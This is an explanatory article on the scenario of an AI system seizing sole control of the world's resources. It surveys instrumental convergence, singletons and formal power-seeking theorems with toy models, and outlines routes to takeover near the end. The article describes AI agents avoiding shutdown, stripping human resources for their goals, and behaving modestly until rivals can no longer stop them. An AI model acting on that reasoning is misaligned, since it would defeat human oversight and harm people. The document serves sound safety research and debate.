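# AI Taking Sole Control of All Resources: The Scenario and the Case for Planning Early

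## What it would mean for an AI system to control all resources

Sole control of all resources is a scenario in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm. One AI system comes to decide what happens to all, or nearly all, of the world's energy, matter, computing power, money and land, and no person or institution can overrule it or take those things back. The scenario does not require a system that hates people. In the simplest version, developers build a capable system and give it a goal slightly different from the one they intended. More computers, electricity and money would always help the system do better at that goal, so it keeps acquiring them by purchase, persuasion, theft or force until no one else controls any resources.

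An AI system could control all resources whether or not people survive. People could live in comfort and still have lost the ability to shape their own future, which writers on the subject call disempowerment.

### Terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from economics and decision theory, and a chess-playing robot can illustrate most of it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro used this example, which might seem harmless, in a talk in Memphis in March 2008.

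An *agent* is a system that chooses actions according to how well they serve its goals. In the published transcript *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) left open the goal and how engineers build the system, for example from neural networks or theorem provers. A chess program that picks the move most likely to win is an agent in this sense, but a printed table of chess openings is not.

A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, a higher number meaning that the agent prefers it. Say the robot gives a win 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. When it cannot be sure what will follow from an action *a*, it weights the number for each outcome *o* by the outcome's probability and adds up the results, which gives the action's expected utility:

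EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

An attacking move that wins half the time and loses half the time scores 0.5. A quiet move that wins 20% of the time, draws 70% and loses 10% scores 0.2 + 0.35 = 0.55, so the robot plays the quiet move. Omohundro expects advanced systems to behave this way because of a theorem from economics that an agent whose choices fit no utility function can be exploited. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off. The theorem does not settle how real minds work. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, Burden et al. (2023) point out that humans do not obviously maximise any utility function, so human-level intelligence cannot require it. They leave open whether more intelligent machines would.

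A *final goal* is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is what it pursues only as a means. Omohundro's robot has good chess as its final goal, but in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) it also benefits from money, which buys chess books and tutoring. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gives the example that few people have a drive to fill out a tax return, yet doing so serves nearly everybody's ends. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he gave the name *instrumental convergence* to the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. For example, a machine that calculates digits of pi and a machine that plays chess could both use more computers.

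A *resource* is anything that widens the range of things an agent can do. Omohundro lists physical resources: space, time, free energy and matter. Money, land, computing power and access, such as a password to a company's payment system, also count because an agent can often trade one resource for another.

A *misaligned* system has goals that differ from those its developers or users meant it to have. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The factory makes so many unsalable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner wanted profit rather than output, but nobody could have told the two goals apart as long as customers kept buying.

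Finally, *sole control* means that one agent, or several acting as one, decides how to use resources and nobody else can veto or reverse the decision. Large holdings alone do not give an agent sole control. For example, a shareholder with 51% of the votes can run a company, but a court can still block a merger and a government can break the company up.

### The four steps

The scenario depends on four claims, all of which have to hold:

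1. The system wants more resources than it has.
2. It can get them.
3. Nobody can stop it in time, or reverse what it has done.
4. The result is bad for people.

Each can fail on its own. A system may have no use for more resources. Bostrom himself accepts that an agent without the technology to turn raw matter into something useful will often find acquiring it not worth the effort, and the same may be true of an agent among competitors of similar power. J. Dmitri Gallow, a philosopher at the Australian Catholic University, raises a stronger doubt. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, he used decision theory to test whether agents with different desires would have reason to choose the same means, and concluded that an agent with randomly selected desires has no better than even odds of choosing to acquire resources.

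A system can also seek more resources and fail to get them, whether because it lacks the skill or access or because others have already secured them.

Wiener explained why being able to switch a machine off is not enough to control it. Human control depends on feedback, so an operator has to know what the machine is doing before deciding to intervene. He compared an operator without that knowledge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have healthy muscles but cannot stand because no signal reports the position of the limbs. If the machine works faster than people can follow, they may learn only afterwards that they should have turned it off. If an AI system needs power stations and factories, its takeover could fail at that stage, because these are large, visible and slow to acquire, which gives people time to notice and intervene.

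Even complete control by an AI system might turn out well. Bostrom accepts that designers could build a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, that values human welfare. They might instead place a system with some other final goal in circumstances where serving people is the best way to reach that goal. Bostrom considers this second approach much less reliable. For example, an agent whose goal is to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people because that yields more digits, but it would stop once it expected to get more digits by destroying the human species.

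The scenario requires all four claims to be true, so refuting any one of them is enough to reject it. If someone gives each claim a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four are true is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. At 90% for each claim, it is about 66%. A difference of 40 percentage points on each claim therefore produces a more than tenfold difference in the result. Treating the four claims as independent would understate the risk, because a system skilled enough to amass money and computers would probably also be good at evading shutdown.

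### Singletons and decisive advantages

Bostrom's concept of a singleton recurs throughout the literature. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

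The concept of a singleton is broader than world government, and a singleton could be good or bad. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. It might contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does, and a machine in this role might enforce a few background conditions so discreetly that the inhabitants hardly notice it. Bostrom saw advantages in a singleton because it could end arms races and prevent a wasteful scramble to colonise space. He thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form one.

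The drawback of a singleton is that nothing outside it can correct it if it goes bad. If one state ruins its economy, other states may overtake it or intervene. Its people may emigrate, its neighbours' inventions may filter in, and their example may inspire reform. Bostrom added that surveillance and other security technologies might make a singleton permanently stable. A bad singleton might therefore never end, unlike most bad governments, so it matters a great deal whether anyone can reverse the outcome.

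A large enough lead over everyone else would allow an agent to form a singleton. Bostrom's term for this lead changed over the years. The 2005 note describes a "decisive lead", won through a breakthrough in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology, which the holder could use to keep others from catching up. The 2012 paper describes a "decisive advantage", which the first superintelligence might obtain. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom settled on *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. Because this advantage is a capability, an agent could have it and choose not to form a singleton. In these terms, the scenario of sole control is a singleton whose top-level agency is an AI system. Bostrom describes such a system as one without significant rivals or opposition, able "to determine global policy unilaterally".

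### What the scenario is not

People could use AI to seize power for themselves. The 2005 note mentions a state, an elite group or an individual who gains superintelligence first and uses it to take enormous resources. Everyone else might lose just as much as if an AI had taken control for itself. But here the AI does what the people controlling it intend, and aligning it better with their wishes would make matters worse. The protection against this is to limit who may command such systems.

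Control could also pass to many AI systems that trade and compete with each other, with none deciding for the rest. The line between this and sole control is blurred, because Bostrom counts any number of agents as one agency if they have converged on the same values. The 2012 paper adds that software agents able to copy themselves and swap memories may be easier to count by their goals than by their bodies. A thousand copies of one system with a shared goal would therefore exercise sole control. Some researchers prefer a concept that covers both cases. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, sort existential risks using "prepotence", roughly the property of an AI technology that would transform the world at least as much as humanity has and that humanity could not stop.

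People can undo some accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of AI systems. The bottle factory fits that definition. Its owner is ruined, but the power switch still works and other firms go on making bottles. The same design flaw could lead to a full warehouse or the loss of the planet, depending on how far the system's reach extends and whether anyone is left who can put things right. Loss of control comes in degrees between these extremes, and researchers have since published scales for them.

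### The idea before 2016

The worry that machines might escape human control is older than the electronic computer. The English writer Samuel Butler raised it in his 1863 essay *Darwin Among the Machines*, and Wiener complained a century later that many people still laughed at such predictions. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, includes Alan Turing, who in 1951 described how intelligent computers might learn and improve. Turing thought that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) reasoned that a good enough machine could design a better one, which would set off an "explosion" of progress. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and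 that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people. A year later, Wiener warned that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they need to know beforehand that its goal is the one they actually want, and not something that merely resembles it.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the 1965 paper that made the idea famous, Good wrote that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

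These early passages concern control and the purposes of machines, with little mention of resources. Physical power became prominent in the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. According to Burden et al., in Yudkowsky's default scenario the first self-improving AI to surpass humans would have, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world. The scenario leaves open how much of that power the AI would choose to use.

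In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) predicted that goal-seeking systems in general would try to acquire resources. He later condensed the argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), which says that if a system's goal is to play good chess, and more resources would help it play better, then it should try to get more resources. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that will be present unless designers counteract it, not one that every system must have. Bostrom's 2012 paper recast the argument as instrumental convergence, and *Superintelligence*, which Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised, brought it to a wide public. The best-known illustration is a machine that converts the Earth into a paperclip factory. According to the encyclopedia article *Instrumental convergence*, Bostrom does not believe that this will literally happen and uses it to show the danger of building superintelligent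 machines without knowing how to make them safe.

In 2015 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Stanford, published an essay that listed several global risks from AI. One was "mis-optimization", in which a system is effective at pursuing the wrong objective. He also answered the complaint that it was too early to discuss these risks. The following year he co-authored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

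### Two disputes

People disagree about whether the scenario is too speculative to act on, and some people who take AI risk seriously have raised this concern too. Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, announced the paper in June 2016 in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. He wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative", and he wanted to ground the concerns in real machine learning research. The researcher Ben Garfinkel thought that the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny for the investment that rested on them. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he notes that little has been written on existential accidents apart from Bostrom's work and Yudkowsky's essays. Turing conceded in 1950 that he had no very convincing arguments for his own predictions, but he wrote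 that conjectures matter because they suggest useful lines of research.

The other dispute is over whether work done before the dangerous systems exist accomplishes anything. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, watched all four White House symposia on AI in the summer of 2016. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, recalls how often researchers insisted that the talks should deal only with short-term issues. Andrew Ng similarly compared fears about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Wiener had already argued the opposite in 1960. Because understanding a machine can take far longer than the machine takes to act, he argued, people's understanding has to keep pace with what their machines can do if they are to avoid disaster.

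Whether an AI system is likely to take sole control is a separate question from whether early work on the problem is worthwhile. Someone might think sole control unlikely and still favour early work as a precaution that takes little effort. Someone else might think it likely but expect research done too soon to be about the wrong kind of machine.

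## Why an AI system might take resources it does not care about

The scenario begins with the claim that a capable system would seek more resources than it has. Omohundro and Bostrom argued for this in prose, using examples of chess robots and machines that calculate pi. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned the argument into a small mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). They wrote the paper partly to answer people who doubted that a machine with no interest in humans would bother them. The physicist Frank Tipler, for instance, had asserted that resources are so plentiful that powerful agents would leave humanity alone.

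### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into *n* regions. Each region *i* has a state *s*ᵢ, and at each time step the agent chooses an action for each region. That action and the region's current state determine its next state. Regions affect each other only through resources, which the agent can collect in one region and use in another.

The agent keeps a pool of resources, which can include methods such as a way of turning ore into steel. At each step, it decides how much to send to each region. The resources it sends to a region determine what it can do there, just as a mining company needs equipment to drill. An action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. The agent can also always do nothing, which uses no resources.

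The agent has a utility function for each region and adds up the results:

U(*s*) = U₁(*s*₁) + U₂(*s*₂) + … + Uₙ(*s*ₙ)

Only the final state of the universe counts. The agent picks the plan with the highest total that its resources allow.

An agent is *indifferent* to a region if its utility for that region is the same whatever happens there. A machine whose goal is to compute digits of pi is indifferent to a valley if it has no preference about whether the valley holds a forest, a town or bare rock.

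Whether the agent leaves the valley alone depends on whether the valley offers what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a *cheap lunch*. This is a plan for one region that never returns fewer resources than the agent put in, and at some step returns something new. Their example is solar panels, which take a lot of energy to make and later give back more. A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's plans for the other regions if it uses only resources those plans leave idle.

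### Three theorems about taking

Theorem 1 concerns an agent that is indifferent to region *i*. If one of its optimal plans is compatible with a cheap lunch in *i*, then at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region. To see why, start with an optimal plan *b* that leaves the region alone and add the cheap lunch *c*. Nothing changes outside the region, because the lunch uses only idle resources. Nothing inside the region affects the agent's utility. Therefore

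U(*b* with *c*) = U(*b*)

and the combined plan is optimal too. This is a weak result. An agent with no use for the proceeds might take them or might not.

In Theorem 2 the agent does have a use for them. Let *u* be the highest utility it can get from all the other regions with no extra resources. Suppose that a cheap lunch in region *i* yields enough to carry out a plan *b* elsewhere, and that

U(*b*) > *u*

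Then every optimal plan takes resources from region *i*. A plan that takes nothing from region *i* scores at most *u* from the other regions, plus a constant from region *i*. A plan that eats the lunch and follows *b* scores U(*b*) plus the same constant, which is more.

Theorem 3 drops the assumption of indifference. Let Δ*u*ᵢ be the gap between the agent's utility for the best state of region *i* and for the worst, which is the most it could lose by ruining the region. If

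U(*b*) > *u* + Δ*u*ᵢ

every optimal plan still takes resources from region *i*. Even if the region goes from its best state to its worst, the gain elsewhere more than covers the loss.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that the proofs are easy, and that anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious will find the theorems trivial. The theorems are useful because they replace a general worry with a condition one can check. An agent that cares about a region can still have good reason to strip it of resources, and how much it would have to care to leave the region alone depends on what it could do with those resources.

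### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy model called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. Burning a 0 or a 1 releases one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. Flipping a bit between 0 and 1 uses one unit. The agent gives each region a weight of zero or more, multiplies the number of 1s in the region by that weight, and adds up the results.

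Suppose that people live in a region of four 1s, and a second region holds four 0s. The agent gives the human region a weight of 0.1 and the other region a weight of 1. It starts with no energy, so it must burn some bits before it can flip others. If it spares the human region, it has to burn two of the outside 0s to flip the other two, and it ends with a value of 2 + 4 × 0.1 = 2.4. If it burns all four human bits instead, it has enough energy to flip all four outside 0s and ends with a value of 4. So it strips the human region even though it places some value on it.

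| Plan | 1s left in the human region | 1s outside | Utility at weight 0.1 | Utility at weight 0.5 | Utility at weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare the human region | 4 | 2 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Burn two human bits | 2 | 3 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Burn all four human bits | 0 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The agent gets one extra 1 outside by burning two human bits. One of them powers the flip, and the other replaces an outside bit the agent would otherwise have burned as fuel. The agent therefore gains from burning human bits as long as two of them are worth less to it than one outside bit, which means it gives each human bit a weight below 0.5.

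Theorem 3 gives the same threshold. Without the human region's resources, the agent can achieve a utility of at most *u* = 2 outside the region. With the region's energy, it reaches U(*b*) = 4. If the human region has weight *w*, ruining it lowers the agent's utility by at most 4*w*. The agent therefore takes the energy if 4 > 2 + 4*w*, which holds whenever *w* is below 0.5. Above that weight, it spares the region.

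Even a high weight on the human region may not give people what they want, because it multiplies the agent's standard for a good region, not theirs. Suppose people want their region to read 1010, and the agent gives it a weight of 2. The agent then burns three outside bits and uses the energy to flip the last outside bit and both of the human 0s. The human region now reads 1111, and the agent's total is 4 × 2 + 1 = 9. If the agent had left the human region alone, its total would have been at most 6. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove the general version: for any positive weight, an optimal plan leaves at most one 0 in the human region and burns all the remaining bits or sets them to 1. Similarly, a system that cared very much about the number of trees on Earth might plant forests over the cities.

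The toy model also shows when Tipler would be right. If we add a third region with four bits that the agent does not care about, the agent burns those bits, flips all four outside 0s and has no use for more energy. A weight of 0.01 is then enough to protect the human region. Abundance protects people here because the agent runs out of things to do. If the outside row were long enough, the agent would go on to burn everything within reach. The same would apply to a machine whose goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible, since there is always another digit to compute.

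Even if the asteroid belt has more energy than the Earth, such an agent can use both, and will do so unless collecting the Earth's energy would use more resources than it gained. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that it would. They cite an estimate that each square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, about three kilowatt-hours, and holds an average of ten times that amount as chemical energy in living matter.

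The model leaves out much of what would make taking resources hard. Its agent finds the best plan for the whole universe without effort and knows how every action will turn out. It also stands outside the world it acts on, so nobody can damage it. People appear only as part of how a region responds, and the agent would trade with them if that yielded more than taking. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that the theorems may have little bearing on which plans a real program, with limited time and knowledge, would find.

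### An agent with random goals

Any result of this kind depends on the particular world and utility function in the model, but Bostrom meant his claim about instrumental convergence to cover a wide range of goals and situations. He combined it with his orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, knowing that a system is very intelligent tells us almost nothing about its goals. One way to represent this ignorance is to draw the system's goals at random and ask what it would probably do.

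Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes this approach. His agent moves through a decision tree, choosing the branch at some points while chance determines it at others. Each path ends in one of a fixed list of outcomes. A plan gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent's power in a given position is the range of lotteries it can bring about from there.

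His *random agent* maximises expected utility, with a utility function drawn under three conditions. The draw favours no outcome over any other. Every possible utility function has some chance of being drawn. The chance of drawing one that values all outcomes equally is zero, since an agent with that function would in effect have no goals. When two options are equally good, the agent picks one at random.

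Tarsney compares positions in four ways. The simplest is inclusion, where one position offers every lottery the other does and some more. A random agent is more likely to choose the larger set, but not certain to, because the extra lotteries may not serve its goals. A stricter comparison, interiority, requires the better position to widen the agent's options in every direction, so that the agent can take any lottery available in the weaker position and shift a little probability from any outcome to any other.

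Tarsney proves in Proposition 2 that a random agent offered such a position takes it with probability 1. Unless the agent likes all outcomes equally, it could improve on the best lottery available in the weaker position by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The stronger position always allows that move, so it always contains a lottery the agent prefers. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can widen an agent's options in roughly this way, though he admits that this takes a good deal of idealisation.

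The two remaining comparisons measure only how much control the agent has, regardless of which outcomes it can control. A bar where customers choose between beer and wine gives them more power in this sense than one where the barman tosses a coin between tea and coffee, but someone who dislikes alcohol will still go to the second bar. Under these looser comparisons, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, and strictly more likely if the more powerful position has some margin in every direction, but it may well choose the less powerful one.

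An agent that prefers a more powerful position should also be willing to take risks to reach it. Suppose its present position is worth 0.6 to it, the more powerful position 0.9, and the outcome of a failed attempt 0. If the probability of failure is *p*, making the attempt has the higher expected value when (1 − *p*) × 0.9 > 0.6, so the agent will accept any risk of failure below one in three.

Real choices are seldom this simple, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that, even in principle, no ranking of all positions by power can guarantee that a random agent leans towards the higher-ranked of two positions.

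His proof uses a choice between two positions, which is easy to follow with four outcomes. The first position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, with three outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, does better in the first position, where it can rule out the bad outcome and expect 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and three worth 0, does better in the second, where it can expect 1/2 rather than 1/3. Which position counts as more powerful therefore depends on the agent's goals, and a random draw does not settle how many agents will be of each type.

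The difficulty disappears when power is absolute. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would do at least as well as it could from any other position, whatever its goals. A position close to this would be nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that the argument is most predictive for agents with a real chance of absolute or near-absolute power. It is much less predictive in a world with many agents, like the present one, where even the strongest have no hope of such power and pursuing power is very risky.

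This matters for the scenario of sole control because the system's motive to seize control may depend on its opportunity to do so. A system with good reason to behave modestly among strong rivals may have good reason to seize control once nobody can stop it. Its good behaviour among rivals would then be poor evidence of how it would behave once they could no longer stop it.

Tarsney does not claim to have shown that people would lose out. Power in his sense need not come at anyone's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. The case would be different if people and machines wanted different things and did not give way, but he leaves the mathematics of that case to others. He also does not argue that real AI systems will have random goals.

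### Options and the off switch

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the best-known theorem in this literature in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state as, roughly, how well the agent could do from there on average across many reward functions. To say what holds for "most" reward functions, they take any reward function, shuffle which states get which rewards, and count the results. If the options that follow one choice include a relabelled copy of the options that follow another, the first choice is better under at least as many shuffles as the second. Being switched off is a state with no exits, so an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run usually does better by avoiding it. For example, if the agent could stay for ever in any of three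 states, one of them shutdown, and their rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, shutdown is the best state only one time in three.

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents gather resources at other agents' expense. They also built a small environment in which seeking power is a mistake for most goals. One route leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and the other to a position with a power of 2/3, but the route to the less powerful position is better for two-thirds of reward functions because the more powerful position is a detour.

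### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would in fact pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Only the last of these supports the scenario, and Thorstad thinks nobody has given a good argument for it. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An argument about AI has to show that a system would care so little about the consequences that it would accept disempowering humanity to gain power.

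Even the modest claim that power helps with most goals requires an account of what it means to promote a goal. Sharadin makes this point about arguments like Bostrom's in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Such an account is easy to give in the Bit Universe, where an agent promotes its goal by raising the weighted number of 1s. It is less clear how a power station would help an agent whose goal is to keep a promise.

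The bank robbery example does not meet Theorem 3's condition, so it does not refute the theorem. Thorstad's Δ*u*, the loss he would feel from wronging people, is larger than anything he could gain with the money. The disagreement is over how large Δ*u* will be in an AI system, compared with what the system could gain.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne raise a similar doubt using nation-states. A state that seeks power need not destroy its competitors, because it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people abroad. But a modest weight protects people only if the gains from taking their resources are also modest. The agent that gave the human region a weight of 0.1 still burned it. States also have neighbours that fight back, which makes conquest difficult, whereas a system with near-absolute power would face no such resistance.

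Thorstad (2024) criticises the regional model at length in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He finds it unsurprising that an agent with no concern for humans would treat them badly, and compares this to his own habit of grinding coffee beans every morning, since he cares little for their welfare. But the claim that AI systems would lack concern for humans needs an argument. In the Bit Universe, the weights come from outside the model, presumably from the designers, who could be expected to give the human region a high weight. The agent would then move resources into that region from elsewhere.

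The worked example with a weight of 2 supports the criticism, since the agent burned outside bits to improve the human region. But the "improvement" destroyed the pattern that people liked, a problem the criticism does not resolve. Even if designers can set a high weight, they still have to get the system to value the right things about the region, which is harder.

Thorstad also objects that the model treats the agent as a wise fool, clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to grasp a reason not to. Moral philosophers have long studied how to avoid sacrificing one group for another, and he lists several of their remedies, including absolute prohibitions, risk aversion and limits on how much utility anything can have. He also proposes that the agent estimate the probability that people would consider an action non-catastrophic, and multiply the action's utility by that probability.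 In the Bit Universe with a weight of 0.1, sparing people gives a utility of 2.4 and stripping their region gives 4. If the agent thinks the probability that people would consider the stripping non-catastrophic is below 0.6, the adjusted utility of stripping is less than 2.4, so the agent spares them.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that engineers can write this multiplication into a system's goals and that the system's estimates are honest and accurate. Developers of current systems mostly shape goals through training and then have to find out what the system has learned. Thorstad replies that the claim of difficulty also needs an argument, and that today's language models already reproduce many human moral judgements. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it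 would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused. An answer in a chat is weak evidence of what a system would do with its own money and access, but researchers have since begun to measure that behaviour.

Thorstad offers a counterexample to the theorem of Turner and colleagues. It replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Because Dreamland contains so many states, the theorem now implies that entering it would be best for the agent under most reward functions. Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but Dreamland would then be an easy substitute for the off switch. They could instead answer that a sophisticated agent would see the states in Dreamland as much the same and value them accordingly. That answer is plausible, but it implies that the number of states a choice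 leads to is not a good guide to what an agent would do.

Thorstad adds that we learn little about an actual agent by shuffling its goals. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers on paper does not show that he could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes increases the number of shuffles in which he would prefer a crime, but it does not make him more dangerous.

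These are strong objections to arguments that count goals. They have less force against the regional model, which doesn't count goals because it predicts what a single agent with a given utility function will do. They also don't apply to Tarsney's Proposition 2, which holds for every agent that prefers some outcomes to others. His looser comparisons do depend on a symmetric draw of goals, so the objections apply to them as much as to Turner's theorem.

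### When the agent cares how it gets there

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes, as Thorstad does, between what would be useful to have and what it makes sense to pursue. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he would rather have the time it would take. A machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources or develop advanced technology first, because doing so would delay the milk.

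His even odds that the agent will acquire resources come from a result about a single choice between two actions. When the agent's desires are random, every set of desires that makes taking resources the better choice has an equally probable counterpart that makes it the worse one.

Gallow finds three biases. With three or more options, an agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. In many simple cases, it is more likely to keep its present desires than to change them. In a series of choices, it tends to favour actions that leave it more choices later. For example, if an agent is offered ten prizes, one a day, and taking a prize ends the game, the first prize has only a one in ten chance of being its favourite, so it will probably wait.

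An agent that prefers to have more choices later may still risk its own survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Roulette offers more possible choices, so an agent with random desires is biased towards it, despite a one-in-six chance of dying each time. It is also unclear whether human extinction would leave a machine with more choices or fewer, since people tend to force decisions on anyone who lives among them.

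Gallow and Tarsney can both be right because they make different assumptions about what the agent may care about. Gallow lets the agent have desires about anything that happens, including its own conduct, so a machine calculating pi might dislike interrupting its work to dismantle a city. The agent in the Bit Universe cares only about the final pattern of bits, so it cannot have such a preference. If outcomes include a record of how the agent reached them, two different choices never lead to the same outcome. Neither choice can then lead to every outcome the other can, so Proposition 2 does not apply.

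The random desires Gallow assumes are also stranger than any goal people are likely to give a machine. In his model, the value an agent places on one possible world is independent of the value it places on another. Such an agent might love a world with a million digits of pi and hate one with a million and one. Ordinary goals are more regular. Someone who wants profit usually wants more profit, and resources help with goals of that type. This limits how far his theorem applies to real systems, but it also supports his wider point. Anyone who replies this way is assuming something about the system's goals, and Gallow concludes that the danger depends on such assumptions, which only empirical work can test.

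### Weaker wants and other ways of choosing

Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Tarsney, and Gallow all assume an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility. A real system might instead settle for any option that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called *satisficing*.

In the Bit Universe with a human weight of 0.1, an agent that accepts any total of at least 2 can spare the human region, since that gives 2.4. But nothing requires it to, because stripping the region gives 4, which is also acceptable. If the agent requires at least 3, every acceptable plan burns human bits. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that a satisficer like this might reach its target by building a powerful maximiser, so a low target alone may not make a system safe.

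*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends the counting argument to agents of this kind. In one example, three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Two of them form a pair and the third stands alone. A maximiser picks from the pair in four of the six orders. A satisficer that chooses at random among outcomes worth at least 3 always picks from the pair in two of the orders, and does so half the time in the other four. On average, both pick from the pair two times in three, as does an agent that always picks its *worst* outcome. The tendency therefore does not depend on skilful maximising. It arises because the pair contains more outcomes, so it is open to Thorstad's objection about Dreamland.

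The human region is safer when the agent's goals elsewhere are limited. Suppose the agent's only aim outside the human region is to have two 1s there. It can get them by burning the other two outside bits, so it gains nothing by taking energy from the human region. The condition in Theorem 2 is therefore not met, and any positive weight the agent places on the human region is enough to protect it. An agent that places no weight on the region might still take its resources, because under Theorem 1 it has no reason not to.

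This protection weakens if the agent cannot be sure of success. Suppose each flip works nine times in ten, a failed flip wastes its energy, and reaching the target is worth 1. With two units of energy, the agent needs both flips to work, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Burning one human bit gives it enough energy for a third attempt and raises the probability to 97.2%. The agent now leaves the region intact only if each human bit is worth more than 0.162 to it. So a system with a modest aim can benefit from extra resources as insurance, although each extra unit adds less to its chance of success than the one before.

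An agent might also dislike taking power as such. Tarsney accepts that if agents can have such an aversion, nobody can be certain that an agent will choose the more powerful position. He suspects that a weaker tendency toward power would remain, because someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it. But developers know something about an agent's goals and can try to train the aversion in. Tarsney considers it unclear whether doing this reliably will be hard, and none of the theorems bears on that question.

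The regional model suggests how strong the aversion would have to be. A penalty for every human bit burned has the same effect as extra weight on the human region. At a weight of 0.1, the agent in the first example spares people if the penalty is above 0.4. Now suppose there are plenty of outside 0s to flip, but only human bits can serve as fuel. Burning one human bit then gains the agent one outside 1, so the penalty has to be above 0.9. If better technology lets one unit of energy flip ten bits, burning one human bit gains the agent ten outside 1s, and the penalty has to be above 9.9. An aversion to taking resources that restrains a weak system may therefore not restrain a stronger one with the same values. An absolute prohibition does not have this problem, but it has to cover every way of gaining control, including buying resources as well as stealing them.

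## How one system could come to hold nearly everything

A system that wants more resources has to get them and keep them when people object. Writers on AI risk describe four main ways this could happen. A system could help build better AI and gain a lead that nobody can overcome. A vast number of copies of one system could act together. A system could invest and trade so well that it comes to own most resources. Or people and firms could hand over control, one decision at a time.

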